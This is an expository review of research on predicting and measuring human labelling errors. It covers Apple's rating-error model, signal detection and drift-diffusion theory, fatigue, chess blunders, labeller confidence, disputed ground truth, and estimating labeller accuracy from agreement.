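*Generalizable Error Modeling for Search Relevance Data Annotation Tasks* (Peters, Hashemi and Rae, 2023) uses 42,611 ratings by 751 labellers, taken from Apple's own quality checks and covering its online stores in 23 countries. For each rating, a labeller saw a search query and one result from music streaming, video streaming or mobile apps, and rated the match on five levels from "Perfect" to "Unacceptable". For the query "Master of Puppets", the Metallica song of that name is perfect and a Taylor Swift song is unacceptable.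 Experts who had helped to write the rating guidelines checked every rating. A rating counted as an error if the expert thought it broke the guidelines, and about 10% did.

The usual way to find errors with a model is to train it to rate the items itself, then flag the human ratings that differ from its own. Peters and colleagues saw several weaknesses in this. The model's rating may differ because the item is too hard for it, and if the model makes the same mistakes as people, it doesn't flag them. It also has to learn every rating task separately. Peters and colleagues instead trained their model to predict whether a rating was wrong, without predicting the right one. This is often an easier problem, and some signs of error, such as a labeller's poor recent record, mean much the same in any task.

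The model was a large set of decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of the trees before it. Its inputs fell into four groups:

- the task, including how popular the query was, its language, and how closely its wording matched the result
- the labeller's record, including their error rates over the past one to four weeks, their experience, and their score on the entry test
- the work session, meaning how long it had lasted and how many tasks the labeller had already done
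- the answer itself, meaning the rating given, the time spent on it, and the length of any comment

For music, the most influential input was the labeller's error rate over the previous 28 days, followed by the rating itself and the time spent on it. For mobile apps, it was the country's store.

Peters and colleagues evaluated the predictions by AUC ("area under the curve"), the probability that the model assigns a higher chance of error to a randomly chosen wrong rating than to a randomly chosen correct one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. On ratings held back from training, the model reached 0.75 for music and 0.65 for each of the other two applications.

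They trained a model on each application and tested it on the others to see whether the patterns carried over. They also trained one model on all three together.

| Training data | AUC on music | AUC on mobile apps | AUC on video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Music | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.61 |
| Mobile apps | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| Video | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.65 |
| All three | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.67 |

Peters and colleagues emphasise the bottom row, which shows that a company can maintain one error model for several tasks. That model was trained on examples from all three tasks, however, so the row doesn't show how well a model would do on a new one. The other rows do show this, and in them the AUC was 0.03 to 0.10 lower than for a model trained on the task itself. On music, the drop was about two fifths of the model's advantage over guessing. The three tasks also shared a rating scale and the same kind of query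 and result, so transfer to essays or chatbot replies would probably be worse.

### What moderate accuracy is good for

An organiser with a limited budget for expert checks can start with the ratings most likely to be wrong. Among the first 100 music ratings checked in this order, an expert would find more than four times as many errors as in a random 100, or roughly 40 instead of 10. To catch 80% of the errors in the music test set, experts would have to check about 3,000 ratings in order of predicted error, 40% fewer than the 5,000 or so needed in random order. About 4% of the ratings in the unchecked half would still be wrong.

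The same model would do harm if a company used it to delete ratings without checking them. Peters and colleagues report a precision of 0.56 for music, but this is an average over both classes, the wrong ratings and the correct ones, so it doesn't mean that 56% of the flagged ratings were wrong. Their other figures imply that the model flagged about 64% of the wrong ratings and 28% of the correct ones. Because correct ratings are much more common, only about one flagged rating in five or six was wrong, so deleting them all would remove four or five good ratings for every bad one.

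The model flagged a rating when it put the probability of an error above 0.5, so its probabilities were also far too high. This doesn't affect an audit, which only needs to rank the ratings by their probability of error, but anyone who used the probabilities to weight votes would first have to recalibrate the model.

Using the predictions also affects the data that the next model learns from. If experts check only suspicious ratings, they will find a much higher error rate than the true one, so the organisers still need a random sample to measure overall quality. Experts who know that the worst cases come first may also become too ready to overturn them. Peters and colleagues recommend choosing ratings with the model but presenting them in random order. When experts make the same mistake as the labellers, they mark the rating as correct, and the model learns to treat it as correct.

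An audit takes place after the labeller has answered, so it can use the rating and the time spent on it, which were two of the three most influential inputs for music. An organiser who wants to decide in advance who should answer a question, or whether to ask it at all, has to predict the error without them. Peters and colleagues say that pilot studies of such predictions were encouraging, but they give no figures.

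## What cognitive science says about the size of an error

Apple's error model was trained on tens of thousands of ratings that experts had already checked. An organiser without such a record can start from psychology, but much of psychology identifies only a bias and its direction. Knowing that people anchor on the first number they see is of little use without knowing how far it shifts their answers. A few theories do predict the size of the error, sometimes from only the share of positive items or the time a person spends on each item.

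### Why people miss rare items

Signal detection theory describes how someone sorts noisy evidence into two classes. Each ad gives a labeller some impression of how much it resembles clickbait, which the theory represents as a single number. Clickbait produces higher numbers on average, but impressions vary, so the bell curves for clickbait and harmless ads overlap. The labeller answers "clickbait" whenever the number exceeds a threshold.

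*Optimal metacognitive decision strategies in signal detection theory* (Maniscalco, Charles and Peters, 2024) explains that two quantities determine how often the labeller errs. Sensitivity, written $d'$ ("d-prime"), is the distance, in standard deviations, between the centres of the two curves. It depends on things like the clarity of the item and the labeller's ability and attention. The criterion, $c$, is the position of the threshold, which the labeller largely controls.

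Measure $c$ from the midpoint between the curves, so that harmless ads centre on $-d'/2$ and clickbait on $d'/2$. Let $\Phi(z)$ be the share of a standard bell curve below $z$, and let $\pi$ be the prevalence, the share of items that are positive. The labeller misses a share $\Phi(c - d'/2)$ of the clickbait and raises a false alarm on a share $\Phi(-c - d'/2)$ of the harmless ads. Their accuracy is

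$$\pi\left[1-\Phi\left(c-\tfrac{d'}{2}\right)\right] + (1-\pi)\,\Phi\left(c+\tfrac{d'}{2}\right)$$

Raising the criterion slightly loses some correct "clickbait" answers and gains some correct "harmless" ones. Accuracy peaks where the loss equals the gain. With $\varphi$ for the height of the bell curve, that happens when

$$\pi\,\varphi\left(c-\tfrac{d'}{2}\right) = (1-\pi)\,\varphi\left(c+\tfrac{d'}{2}\right)$$

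The ratio of the first height to the second simplifies to $e^{c\,d'}$, so the best criterion is

$$c^* = \frac{\ln\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}}{d'}$$

For a labeller with a sensitivity of 1.5, the formula gives these error rates:

| Positive items | Best criterion | Misses | False alarms | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 23% | 23% | 23% |
| 30% | 0.56 | 43% | 9% | 19% |
| 10% | 1.46 | 76% | 1% | 9% |
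| 1% | 3.06 | 99% | under 0.01% | 1% |

When positives fall from half the items to a tenth, the share of positives that the labeller misses rises from 23% to 76%, even though the labeller sees just as well and tries just as hard. This is the prevalence effect, and here it happens because the labeller is making as few total mistakes as possible. The overall error rate falls at the same time, so an organiser who tracked only that rate would think quality had improved.

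Majority voting makes the problem worse. If seven such labellers judged each ad independently at a prevalence of 10%, their majority would find only 6% of the clickbait.

The formula treats a miss and a false alarm as equally bad. *Affective Bias Through the Lens of Signal Detection Theory* gives a more general version that also includes the value of each outcome. If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, this exactly offsets a prevalence of 10%, and the best criterion returns to the midpoint. In principle, then, an organiser could remove the effect by paying labellers more for finding positives.

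### How far people follow the formula

People respond to frequencies much more than to payoffs. In *Type-1 and type-2 decisions feature computational noise of similar magnitude*, Zheng, Xue and colleagues (2026) showed online participants two squares of dots for 0.3 seconds and asked which contained more. Before some trials, participants read that one side was three times as likely to be correct. The median criterion moved to 0.58, against an ideal of 0.76. Before other trials, they read that a correct answer on one side would earn three points instead of one, which should have the same effect on someone who wants points. The criterion moved to only 0.19, against an ideal of 0.69. Across both sides, and whether the message came before or after the dots, people moved about three quarters of the ideal distance for frequencies and about a third for payoffs.

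The favoured side was correct on only 66% of those trials, which was lower than the announced odds. The ideal criterion for the real odds would have been about 0.46, so the participants overshot. They received no feedback on their answers and evidently relied on the odds the experimenters had announced.

A labeller who made three quarters of the ideal shift in the earlier example would miss 64% of the rare clickbait instead of 76%. People also shifted less than the ideal in older experiments. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes the first of these, in which misses rose from 7% to 30% as the share of displays with a target fell from 50% to 1%. Under the formula, an observer with miss and false alarm rates of 7% at 50% prevalence should miss about 53% of targets at 1%.

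The shortfall seems to grow as the task gets harder. In *Suboptimal but intact integration of Bayesian components during perceptual decision-making in autism*, participants with and without autism strayed further from the ideal criterion when the images had lower contrast. One possible reason is probability matching, in which people give each answer about as often as it is likely to be right rather than always giving the more likely one. In *Human online adaptation to changes in prior probability*, people fell further short when they chose between two answers than when they set the threshold directly. This offers some support for probability matching, because misjudging the frequencies alone would have affected both tasks equally.

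*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications on visual search. When targets were rare, the criterion shifted by an average of 1.8 standard deviations, a very large effect for psychology, but sensitivity did not reliably change. Professional searchers, such as radiologists, shifted about as much as novices. The average is probably too high, because smaller studies reported larger shifts and more than half of the eligible comparisons lacked usable data.

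The most important result in that review for labelling is that the shift was considerably larger when people learned after every item whether they had been right. Some experiments in which people sort items one at a time without feedback have found the opposite effect. As examples of a category become rarer, people widen the category to include things they would previously have left out. Caruso and colleagues suggest that feedback keeps confirming how rare the targets are, whereas people without it may come to doubt their idea of the target. Labellers rarely get feedback on every item, so an organiser can't assume that rare positives will lead to misses. The section on correcting labels describes a field experiment that tested this on real labelling work.

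Researchers also disagree about why people miss rare targets. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026), 60 people searched for a letter T among Ls, with a T present on either 10% or 50% of 1,420 trials. At the end of a quarter of the trials, they reported whether they had been thinking about the task. The statistical model that best fitted the misses used only mind wandering, but models that also included prevalence fitted almost as well. Dewis and colleagues therefore conclude that prevalence probably acts both directly and through mind wandering.

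The two explanations predict different mistakes. A higher criterion produces more misses but fewer false alarms, whereas people whose minds had wandered made more of both. Better instructions should help if the cause is a higher criterion, while shorter sessions should help more if it is lapses of attention. Mixing in extra positives with known labels should help in either case.

### Evidence, caution and time

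Signal detection theory leaves out how long a person takes to answer. The drift-diffusion model includes this time by treating a decision as a running total of evidence. The total starts halfway between two boundaries, one for each answer, and drifts towards the correct one while noise pushes it back and forth. When the total reaches a boundary, the person gives that answer.

Chávez De la Peña and Vandekerckhove (2025), in *An EZ Bayesian hierarchical drift diffusion model for response time and accuracy*, use a simple version with three quantities. The drift rate $v$ is the average evidence gained per second, which is higher for clear items and able people. The distance between the boundaries, $a$, represents caution. The remaining time, $t_0$, goes on taking in the question and pressing the key. Accuracy and average response time are then

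$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-av}}, \qquad \text{mean time} = t_0 + \frac{a}{2v}\cdot\frac{1-e^{-av}}{1+e^{-av}}$$

Some invented values show the trade-off, leaving out $t_0$:

| Drift rate | Caution | Accuracy | Mean decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 73% | 0.23 seconds |
| 1 | 2 | 88% | 0.76 seconds |
| 1 | 3 | 95% | 1.36 seconds |
| 0.5 | 2 | 73% | 0.92 seconds |

The labellers in the first and last rows are equally accurate for different reasons. The first is hasty and could reach 88% by taking half a second longer. The last has weaker evidence and would need about three seconds per item to reach 88%. A fast answer may therefore mean an easy item or a careless labeller, and an error model that uses response time has to distinguish the two.

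An organiser can do this by estimating the three quantities from a labeller's accuracy on gold items and the mean and variance of their response times. The accuracy formula has the same form as the one in GLAD, Whitehill and colleagues' model, which multiplies a labeller's skill by an item's easiness. GLAD doesn't include response times, so a labeller who only slowed down would appear to have become more skilled.

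### Fatigue, forgetting and order

Fatigue can change a person's error rate by as much as many differences between people do. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study in which 197 radiologists read mammograms in a workshop. The radiologists correctly cleared 82.7% of healthy cases in the early morning but only 71.7% in the late morning. This drop alone doesn't show whether they became worse at telling healthy cases from cancer or more inclined to suspect cancer.

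Some labellers also become less accurate during everyday labelling. Mou and colleagues studied CIFAR-10H, a set of human labels for the same small photographs that Wei and colleagues used. They found nine labellers who had passed the attention checks but lost more than ten percentage points of accuracy between the first and second halves of their sessions. These are the worst cases, and some may be due to chance, so they show how large a decline can be rather than what to expect from a typical labeller.

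Mou and colleagues built a system that assigns each item to a person or a classifier. It uses a recurrent network, which carries information forward from one item to the next, including whether the person's latest checked answers were right. In simulations, this system allocated work better than one that assumed constant accuracy. Some of the simulated people followed the real decline curves from CIFAR-10H. The method needs someone to verify the answers later, and it learns about the person only from the items it sends them.

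There is a well-known curve for forgetting nonsense syllables, but none for forgetting labelling guidelines. In the 1880s the psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus memorised lists of these syllables and measured how much effort he saved when he relearned them. The saving was 58% after twenty minutes, 34% after a day and 21% after a month. Most of the loss comes early, which suggests that labellers may need reminders of the guidelines soon after training. But labellers should forget guidelines much more slowly than nonsense syllables, because guidelines have meaning and labellers practise them daily.

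The order of the items may also affect labelling errors. Eckman, Plank and Kreuter (2024), in *The Science of Data Collection*, argue from survey research that a very hateful post could make the next one seem milder. They also expect labellers to take more shortcuts as a session goes on, as people do in long surveys, but acknowledge that practice could instead make them more accurate. There is preliminary evidence for the first effect. Eckman and colleagues give no sizes for these effects, and for now an error model would have to estimate them from its own data.

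### Blunders in solved chess positions

The item, the person and the available time are hard to compare as causes of error, because few tasks have both data on all three and answers that are known for certain. *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2016) uses chess, where computers have worked out the result of perfect play for every position with at most six pieces. A move is a blunder if it worsens that result, for example by turning a certain win into a draw. The data contain 24.6 million moves by online amateurs and 880,000 by top tournament players.

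The measure of difficulty was simply the share of legal moves that are blunders. If a player is $k$ times as likely to pick any given sound move as any given blunder, and a share $s$ of the moves are blunders, the blunder rate is

$$\frac{s}{k(1-s)+s}$$

The best fit was a $k$ of about 15 for the amateurs and 100 for the top players. With these values, the formula gives blunder rates of 6% for the amateurs and 1% for the top players when half the available moves are blunders, and 38% and 8% when nine in ten are.

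Difficulty mattered more than very large differences in skill. Most amateurs are rated between 1000 and 2000, and a player rated 400 points above an opponent scores about 91% of the available points against them. Yet raising the share of possible moves that were blunders by 0.2 increased the blunder rate more than lowering the player's rating by 600 points. Players rated 2700, among the best in the world, blundered more often when 90% of possible moves were blunders than players rated 1200 did when 30% were.

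Anderson and colleagues then predicted individual blunders in a sample where half the moves were blunders, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Information used | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Difficulty of the position | 75% |
| Ratings of the two players | 55% |
| Time left | 53% |
| All three | 75% |

Within a single position, where difficulty is constant, players' ratings predicted blunders with 62% accuracy, and their remaining time predicted them with 54%. In a few common positions, stronger players blundered more often than weaker ones. No model that gives each labeller a single skill score can reproduce this pattern.

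The blunder rate rose sharply when players had only seconds left in a three-minute game, but hardly varied when they had more than about ten seconds. Players who spent longer on a move were also more likely to blunder, even in the same position. A natural explanation from the drift-diffusion model is that long deliberation usually means the evidence was weak.

Difficulty was the strongest predictor of error in chess, which agrees with the analysis by Chew and colleagues, whose labellers' errors varied more between items than between people. But difficulty in chess was measured using a table of correct answers, and anyone with such a table for ordinary items would not need labellers. Apple's model had to estimate difficulty from the wording and popularity of a search, and its most useful input for music was instead the labeller's recent record. People can judge difficulty to some extent without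 a table. In an online quiz, 720 chess enthusiasts saw pairs of positions and guessed in which one the player had blundered. They were right 69% of the time, compared with 79% for the chess model.

### Models trained on human choices

Other researchers have trained models to predict what people will choose, mostly between gambles. In 2015 and 2018, Ido Erev, Ori Plonsky and colleagues ran competitions in which teams used published choices to predict people's choices on new problems. A psychological model won the first, and a machine-learning system that used the same psychological ideas as inputs won the second. Joshua Peterson and colleagues collected choices on nearly 10,000 problems for a 2021 paper in *Science*. With that much data, flexible neural networks predicted choices better than the classic theories. Because the networks needed so much data, organisers may struggle to learn an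 error model from a few hundred gold items without any theory.

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024), in *Centaur*, studied decisions beyond gambles by fine-tuning a large language model on written records of 160 psychology experiments, with more than ten million choices by over 60,000 people. The model predicted the choices of people left out of its training better than established psychological models did in almost every experiment.

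Centaur's critics object mainly to calling it a model of cognition. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that it models behaviour without proposing any mechanism, and would probably fit any sufficiently regular data, including data people didn't produce. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) points out that a system that thinks and one that doesn't can produce the same answers, so matching people's answers isn't enough to show that a model works as people do.

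An organiser who only wants forecasts could accept both criticisms and still use the model, but the missing mechanism becomes a practical problem when conditions change. Signal detection theory predicts what will happen if positives fall from 10% to 1% of items, even if nobody has observed it, because the theory specifies what changes and what stays the same. With a model like Centaur, the organiser would have to hope that the training data included something similar. Such models also predict choices rather than mistakes, and many choices between gambles have no wrong answer. To turn predicted choices into an error rate, the organiser needs the correct labels.

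### What a labeller's confidence reveals

Asking labellers how sure they are is a much cheaper way to find likely errors. In signal detection theory, confidence depends on how far the evidence lies from the criterion. If the two classes are equally common, a labeller whose evidence is a distance $x$ from the midpoint is right with probability $1/(1+e^{-d'x})$.

If the labeller with a sensitivity of 1.5 reports high confidence exactly when this probability is at least 75%, they will do so on 58% of items. They will be wrong on 12% of those items and 37% of the rest, so confidence is a useful signal. But the confident answers still contain three in ten of the labeller's mistakes, even though this labeller knows exactly how reliable each answer is.

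Real people know less about their own reliability. Zheng and colleagues also asked participants to report high confidence only if they were at least 75% likely to be correct. The median threshold for a confident "right" answer was 0.73, compared with an ideal of 2.00. According to the same model, people at that threshold were only about 60% likely to be correct. Their confidence was still informative, but an organiser who took "at least 75%" literally would trust many answers too much.

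What labellers mean by "confident" also depends on their goal. Maniscalco and colleagues show that an unbiased observer who wants to be confident when right and unconfident when wrong, as often as possible, should always report high confidence, because every answer is more likely to be right than wrong. For a more useful report, an organiser has to state how probable a right answer must be before labellers report confidence, or reward people for admitting doubt.

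People seldom admit doubt when they don't have to. Eckman and colleagues cite an experiment in which fewer than 3% of labellers used a "don't know" button. In another study they cite, labellers flagged items as uncertain more often in some kinds of text, and a classifier struggled with those items too.

A labeller's confidence mainly helps to find errors that come from noisy evidence. If a labeller has misunderstood the definition of clickbait, they will be confident and wrong about an item that clearly fits their mistaken definition. UK AISI's idea of giving less weight to unsure answers would reduce noise, but it could give more weight to this kind of bias.

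### From dots and chess to long answers

Most of these laws come from short tasks with known answers. Zheng and colleagues discarded every answer that took longer than three seconds. Someone comparing two long chatbot replies may read for several minutes and weigh accuracy against tone and completeness, and it is unclear whether one number can represent all that evidence. Voudouris and colleagues expect the familiar distortions to affect such judgments too, but don't estimate by how much. For example, people may stop looking once they find an acceptable answer, or change their preference between two options because of an irrelevant third one.

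Recent attempts to close the gap mostly apply the drift-diffusion model to preference comparisons. If the drift rate depends on how much better one reply seems than the other, strong preferences should lead to fast choices. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) uses this relationship to learn a reward model from both the choice and the time it took. Its training method is designed to keep small errors in the estimated response times from biasing the rewards. *ResponseRank* (2025) also treats response time as a sign of preference strength, and reports evidence that learning the strength of preferences as well as their direction helps models generalise.

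*Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) uses response times to solve a problem that arises when anonymous labellers disagree. Suppose two thirds of them mildly prefer reply A and choose it 70% of the time, while the other third strongly prefer B and choose A only 10% of the time. Overall, A wins half the comparisons, as it would if every labeller were indifferent, yet the average preference leans towards B because the minority feels more strongly. The paper proves that choices combined with response times can distinguish these two cases, which choices alone can't, provided that all labellers are equally cautious. It acknowledges that this assumption may fail in practice.

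Long replies make response times harder to interpret, because much of the time is spent reading, and reading time varies with the length of the text and the speed of the reader. The methods also measure how strongly people prefer a reply, not whether they are right to prefer it. If most labellers quickly choose a flattering reply over a correct one, their speed will look like a sign of strong preference, and the reward model will learn to favour flattery even more.

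## When the right answer is disputed or unknown

An error model predicts how often a labeller will be wrong, which makes sense only if there is a right answer. The experimenters knew the right answers for the digits and chess positions in earlier sections. For many other tasks, people dispute what the right answer is or whether there is only one. For some, a right answer exists but nobody knows it yet.

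### The case for human label variation

In *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, Plank (2022) accepts that a single correct label makes sense for questions like whether an image contains a bird. In one of the paper's less clear examples, someone asks a friend whether everything is OK, and the friend replies that they're just mad at their agent. A labeller deciding whether that means yes or no could reasonably choose either. Plank calls such differences "variation" because "disagreement" implies that the two readings can't both be right.

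On this view, an error model trained on majority labels would partly learn to predict who is in the minority. Suppose twenty people judge jokes about a religion, and the five who practise it find many offensive. The majority vote would count their answers on those jokes as errors, and Dawid and Skene's procedure would then give them less weight on all the other jokes.

Collecting more labels doesn't remove the variation. In language inference, labellers decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Plank cites a study of this task that found plausible variation in at least 20% of its data. *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) describes a later project that collected 100 labels for each of about 3,000 items on which earlier labellers had disagreed. People still disagreed on most of them.

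Plank therefore wants organisers to publish every individual label and to train and test models on the whole spread of answers. If 60 out of 100 labellers take the friend's reply to mean no, a good model would give "no" a probability of 60%.

Some of those 60 people may have misread the question, however. Plank counts slips of attention as errors and calls separating them from legitimate variation an open problem. Gruber, Alber and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation*, complain that most research avoids this problem by treating all variation as noise or all of it as legitimate. They also point out that researchers reason in a circle, taking disagreement as evidence that a task is subjective and then using its subjectivity to decide how much of the disagreement is legitimate.

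Asking the same people twice can help distinguish subjective items from ambiguous ones. Gruber and colleagues explain that labellers may disagree with one another on a subjective item while each gives the same answer every time. On an ambiguous item, the same person may give different answers.

People can be very inconsistent when asked the same question twice. For *Imprecise oracles impose limits to predictability in supervised learning*, Sifar and Srivastava asked 58 people to choose between risky and safe options, then repeated each problem one or two weeks later. The median participant agreed with their own earlier choices at a kappa of only 0.25, much closer to chance than to perfect agreement. These choices had no wrong answers, but someone who reverses a choice within two weeks hardly had a settled view. Agreement was probably lower than it would be for most choices, because the two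 options in each problem were worth the same on average.

### The UK agenda's reply

UK AISI avoids most of this dispute by restricting its research problem. It assumes that an AI output has some "in-theory knowable ground truth quality", even if nobody can see it straight away. For example, the output may have consequences that turn out to be clearly good or clearly bad. This doesn't contradict Plank. Voudouris and colleagues list "plural and contested values" and "expertise-limited verification" as separate bottlenecks in human supervision, and UK AISI sets the first aside to work on the second.

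Applying an error model only to questions with a right answer assumes that someone can tell which questions those are. A single preference comparison may combine a question that has a right answer with one that doesn't. If one reply gives the correct drug dose bluntly and another gives the wrong dose kindly, the dose has a right answer, but how much kindness matters may not. Organisers could ask labellers about the two separately and apply an error model only to the dose.

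The title of a 2026 position paper, *Every Ground Truth is a Human Construction, not an Objective Truth*, goes further than Plank. Even if that is so, labellers can still make mistakes. Somebody has to decide what counts as clickbait, but once they have written a definition, a labeller can misapply it. Similarly, in Apple's error model, a rating counted as wrong if an expert thought it broke the company's guidelines.

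### A framework for shared and individual truths

The measurement framework by Chew and colleagues can describe either situation. Besides the errors that come from the item, the labeller and the moment, it allows the truth itself to differ between people. For labeller $j$ and item $i$, the correct answer is

$$\mu_{ij} = \mu_i + \delta_{ij}$$

where $\mu_i$ is the shared interpretation and $\delta_{ij}$ is that person's stable departure from it. If everyone's $\delta_{ij}$ is zero, there is one truth for all. Otherwise people can differ without being wrong, but they can still be wrong by their own standards. In one of the paper's examples, two labellers disagree about whether "You're being ridiculous" is offensive, and each gives the same answer every time. In another, both consider sarcasm offensive, but one of them keeps failing to notice it in "Whatever you say, boss".

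Chew and colleagues tested the framework on 500 pairs of sentences from the project by Weber-Genzel and colleagues. The project's four labellers could give a pair more than one label, and they wrote a one-sentence reason for each label. At least a month later, they reviewed all 1,933 reasons anonymously, including their own, and decided whether each made sense for its label. Weber-Genzel and colleagues counted a label as an error if everyone who had given it now rejected their own reason. This applied to 129 of the 878 different labels, or 15%.

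The rule doesn't settle every case. One pair consists of a statement that newspaper inserts might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents each and a claim that they can cost as much as $5. One labeller called this a contradiction and later rejected their own reason, but two of the other three labellers accepted that reason.

The analysis described earlier assumed a shared truth, with the label that had the most accepted reasons as the consensus. In a second analysis, for individual truths, Chew and colleagues counted an answer as wrong if the labeller later rejected their own reason. The source of the errors changed completely:

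| Variation in errors (standard deviation in log-odds) | Shared truth | Individual truths |
|---|---|---|
| Between items | 0.74 | 0.05 |
| Between labellers | 0.30 | 1.19 |

An error model would mostly need data on which items are hard if the right answer is the same for every labeller, and on who is labelling if it differs between them. But some of the 1.19 may reflect differences in how willing the four labellers were to admit mistakes, rather than in how many they made.

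The estimate of momentary error, 0.22 in the first analysis, is even weaker because the two "trials" used to calculate it were two ways of scoring the same answers. It therefore provides little evidence about tired or distracted labellers.

Ambiguous items had about nine times the odds of error of other items when labels were judged against a shared truth, but only about two thirds of the odds when they were judged against individual truths. Chew and colleagues suggest that people found their own answers to ambiguous items coherent even when others disagreed. But both results follow partly from how ambiguity was defined. An item counted as ambiguous if reviewers had accepted reasons for more than one label, so any labeller who gave the less popular label was wrong under a shared truth. And when people rejected their own reasons, the item became less likely to count as ambiguous.

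The framework also includes a diagnostic for telling the two situations apart. It models the chance that reviewer $k$ accepts the reason that labeller $j$ gave for item $i$:

$$\ln\frac{P(\text{accept})}{1-P(\text{accept})} = m + \text{item}_i + \text{labeller}_j + \text{reviewer}_k + \text{pair}_{jk}$$

Here $m$ is the average. The pair term is positive if the reviewer accepts this labeller's reasons more often than expected, given the reviewer's strictness and the general quality of the labeller's reasons. The item terms should vary most if there is one truth and some items are just hard, while the terms for people and pairs should vary most if people hold different truths.

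The standard deviations were 1.08 for reviewers, 0.97 for items, 0.48 for pairs and 0.13 for labellers. On a typical item, the average reviewer accepted about 90% of reasons, while a reviewer one standard deviation stricter accepted about 76%. Chew and colleagues conclude that individual truths describe this task better.

I think the numbers support the weaker conclusion that the data are a mixture. Items varied about twice as much as pairs. Reviewer strictness is the largest term, and people can differ in strictness while agreeing about the truth. In four of the sixteen pairs, people reviewed their own reasons, so some of the pair effect may come from them favouring their own arguments. Weber-Genzel and colleagues also drew the items from a collection limited to sentence pairs on which earlier labellers had disagreed, which makes variation look more common than it is.

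Chew and colleagues warn that two people may accept each other's reasons because they share a bad shortcut, such as assuming that sentences with many words in common must agree. This matters a lot for error models, because the diagnostic can't be used to distinguish a shared perspective from a shared mistake.

### When agreement reveals accuracy

Even when nobody knows the correct labels, we can estimate each labeller's accuracy from the labellers' answers alone. This works if each item has one correct label, there are at least three labellers, and their errors are independent.

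Take a yes-or-no task on which labeller $j$ is right with probability $p_j$, whichever answer is correct. Let $a_j = 2p_j - 1$, which is 1 for a perfect labeller and 0 for one who guesses. Two labellers agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

$$P(j \text{ and } k \text{ agree}) = p_jp_k + (1-p_j)(1-p_k) = \frac{1 + a_ja_k}{2}$$

Doubling the agreement rate and subtracting 1 therefore gives the product $a_ja_k$. Three labellers have three such products, which is enough to find each person's value:

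$$a_A^2 = \frac{(a_Aa_B)(a_Aa_C)}{a_Ba_C}$$

If A and B agree on 74% of items, A and C on 66%, and B and C on 62%, the products are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Then $a_A^2$ is 0.64, so $a_A$ is 0.8 and A is right 90% of the time. The same calculation gives 80% for B and 70% for C. With only A and B, the single product of 0.48 would be consistent with A being right 90% of the time and B 80%, the reverse, or both being right about 85% of the time.

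Identifiability is whether data could in principle single out one answer. *InstanT* (2023) and *Multi-Label Noise Transition Matrix Estimation with Label Correlations* (2023) both use a theorem by Kruskal to prove that three independent noisy labels are enough, and *InstanT* also reproduces a proof that two are not. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) shows that with just one labeller, a continuum of error rates and truths fits the same answers.

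Even with three labellers, one ambiguity remains, because $a_A$ could also be −0.8. If A, B and C were right only 10, 20 and 30% of the time and every true label were reversed, their answers would look the same. *A Streaming Algorithm for Crowdsourced Data Classification* (2016) therefore assumes that labellers are mostly right. It also shows that the method fails when one labeller is perfect and all the others guess, because no labeller's answers are then related to any other's, and the method cannot distinguish the perfect labeller from the rest.

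Identifiability also assumes unlimited data. With 200 items, B and C could easily agree on 58% instead of 62% by chance, and A's estimated accuracy would then rise from 90% to 99%.

### How a shared bias hides

Independence is the assumption most likely to fail. Suppose many labellers judge 1,000 ads of three kinds, and 200 of the ads look like news stories. Those 200 are harmless in the first case below. In the second, they are clickbait, but labellers judge them just as they would harmless ads.

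| Kind of ad | Number | Labellers who answer "clickbait" | Truth, case 1 | Truth, case 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blatant | 500 | 90% | clickbait | clickbait |
| Plain product ad | 300 | 10% | harmless | harmless |
| News style | 200 | 10% | harmless | clickbait |
| **Labellers' error rate** | | | **10%** | **26%** |

The answers follow the same pattern in both cases, so no method that uses only the answers can distinguish them. The calculation above would give an estimated error rate of 10% either way. A majority vote of three would be right on 97% of the ads in the first case and 78% in the second.

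Agreement can still put an upper limit on labellers' accuracy. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) proves that if labellers tend to be right on the same items, their average accuracy can't exceed the square root of their average agreement, including each labeller's perfect agreement with themselves. For three labellers on these ads, the limit is 94%. The limit holds in both cases, but it doesn't show how far below 94% the labellers are.

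Four labellers are sometimes enough to detect shared errors. *Independence Tests Without Ground Truth for Noisy Learners* (2020) estimates the accuracy of four classifiers from each group of three. In its experiments, the estimates differed when errors were strongly correlated and matched when they were not. In the table, however, the estimates would match in both cases, so the test would miss the shared bias.

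Researchers who evaluate medical tests without a perfect reference test have the same problem. Three yes-or-no tests produce eight patterns of results, whose frequencies must add up to 1, so only seven of the frequencies are independent. The prevalence of the disease and two error rates for each test make seven unknowns, which leaves no data to estimate shared errors. Schoneberg, Kreienbrock and Campe (2021), in *An Iterative, Frequentist Approach for Latent Class Analysis*, note that tests based on the same biological principle share errors, and that when a model allows for this, the data may no longer give a unique estimate.

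More tests provide more data, but the analyst still has to decide which tests share errors. According to *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models*, this decision should ideally be based on knowledge of how the tests work. For labelling, that knowledge would have to come from psychology or from the instructions all the labellers read. *Latent Class Log‐Linear Models for Estimating Diagnostic Test Accuracy* points out that ignoring shared errors can also bias the estimated prevalence. In the second case above, the estimated share of clickbait would be 50% when the true share is 70%.

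Organisers still have reason to use the method despite these problems. In simulations, *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models* found that wrongly assuming independence was much better than treating one imperfect test as the truth.

### Preferences and irrationality

The problem is even harder when the right answer depends on what a person wants. Suppose a labeller always picks the longer of two replies. Perhaps they like long replies, or perhaps they want accurate ones and mistake length for accuracy. They might even want short replies and choose wrongly every time. All three explanations predict the same choices.

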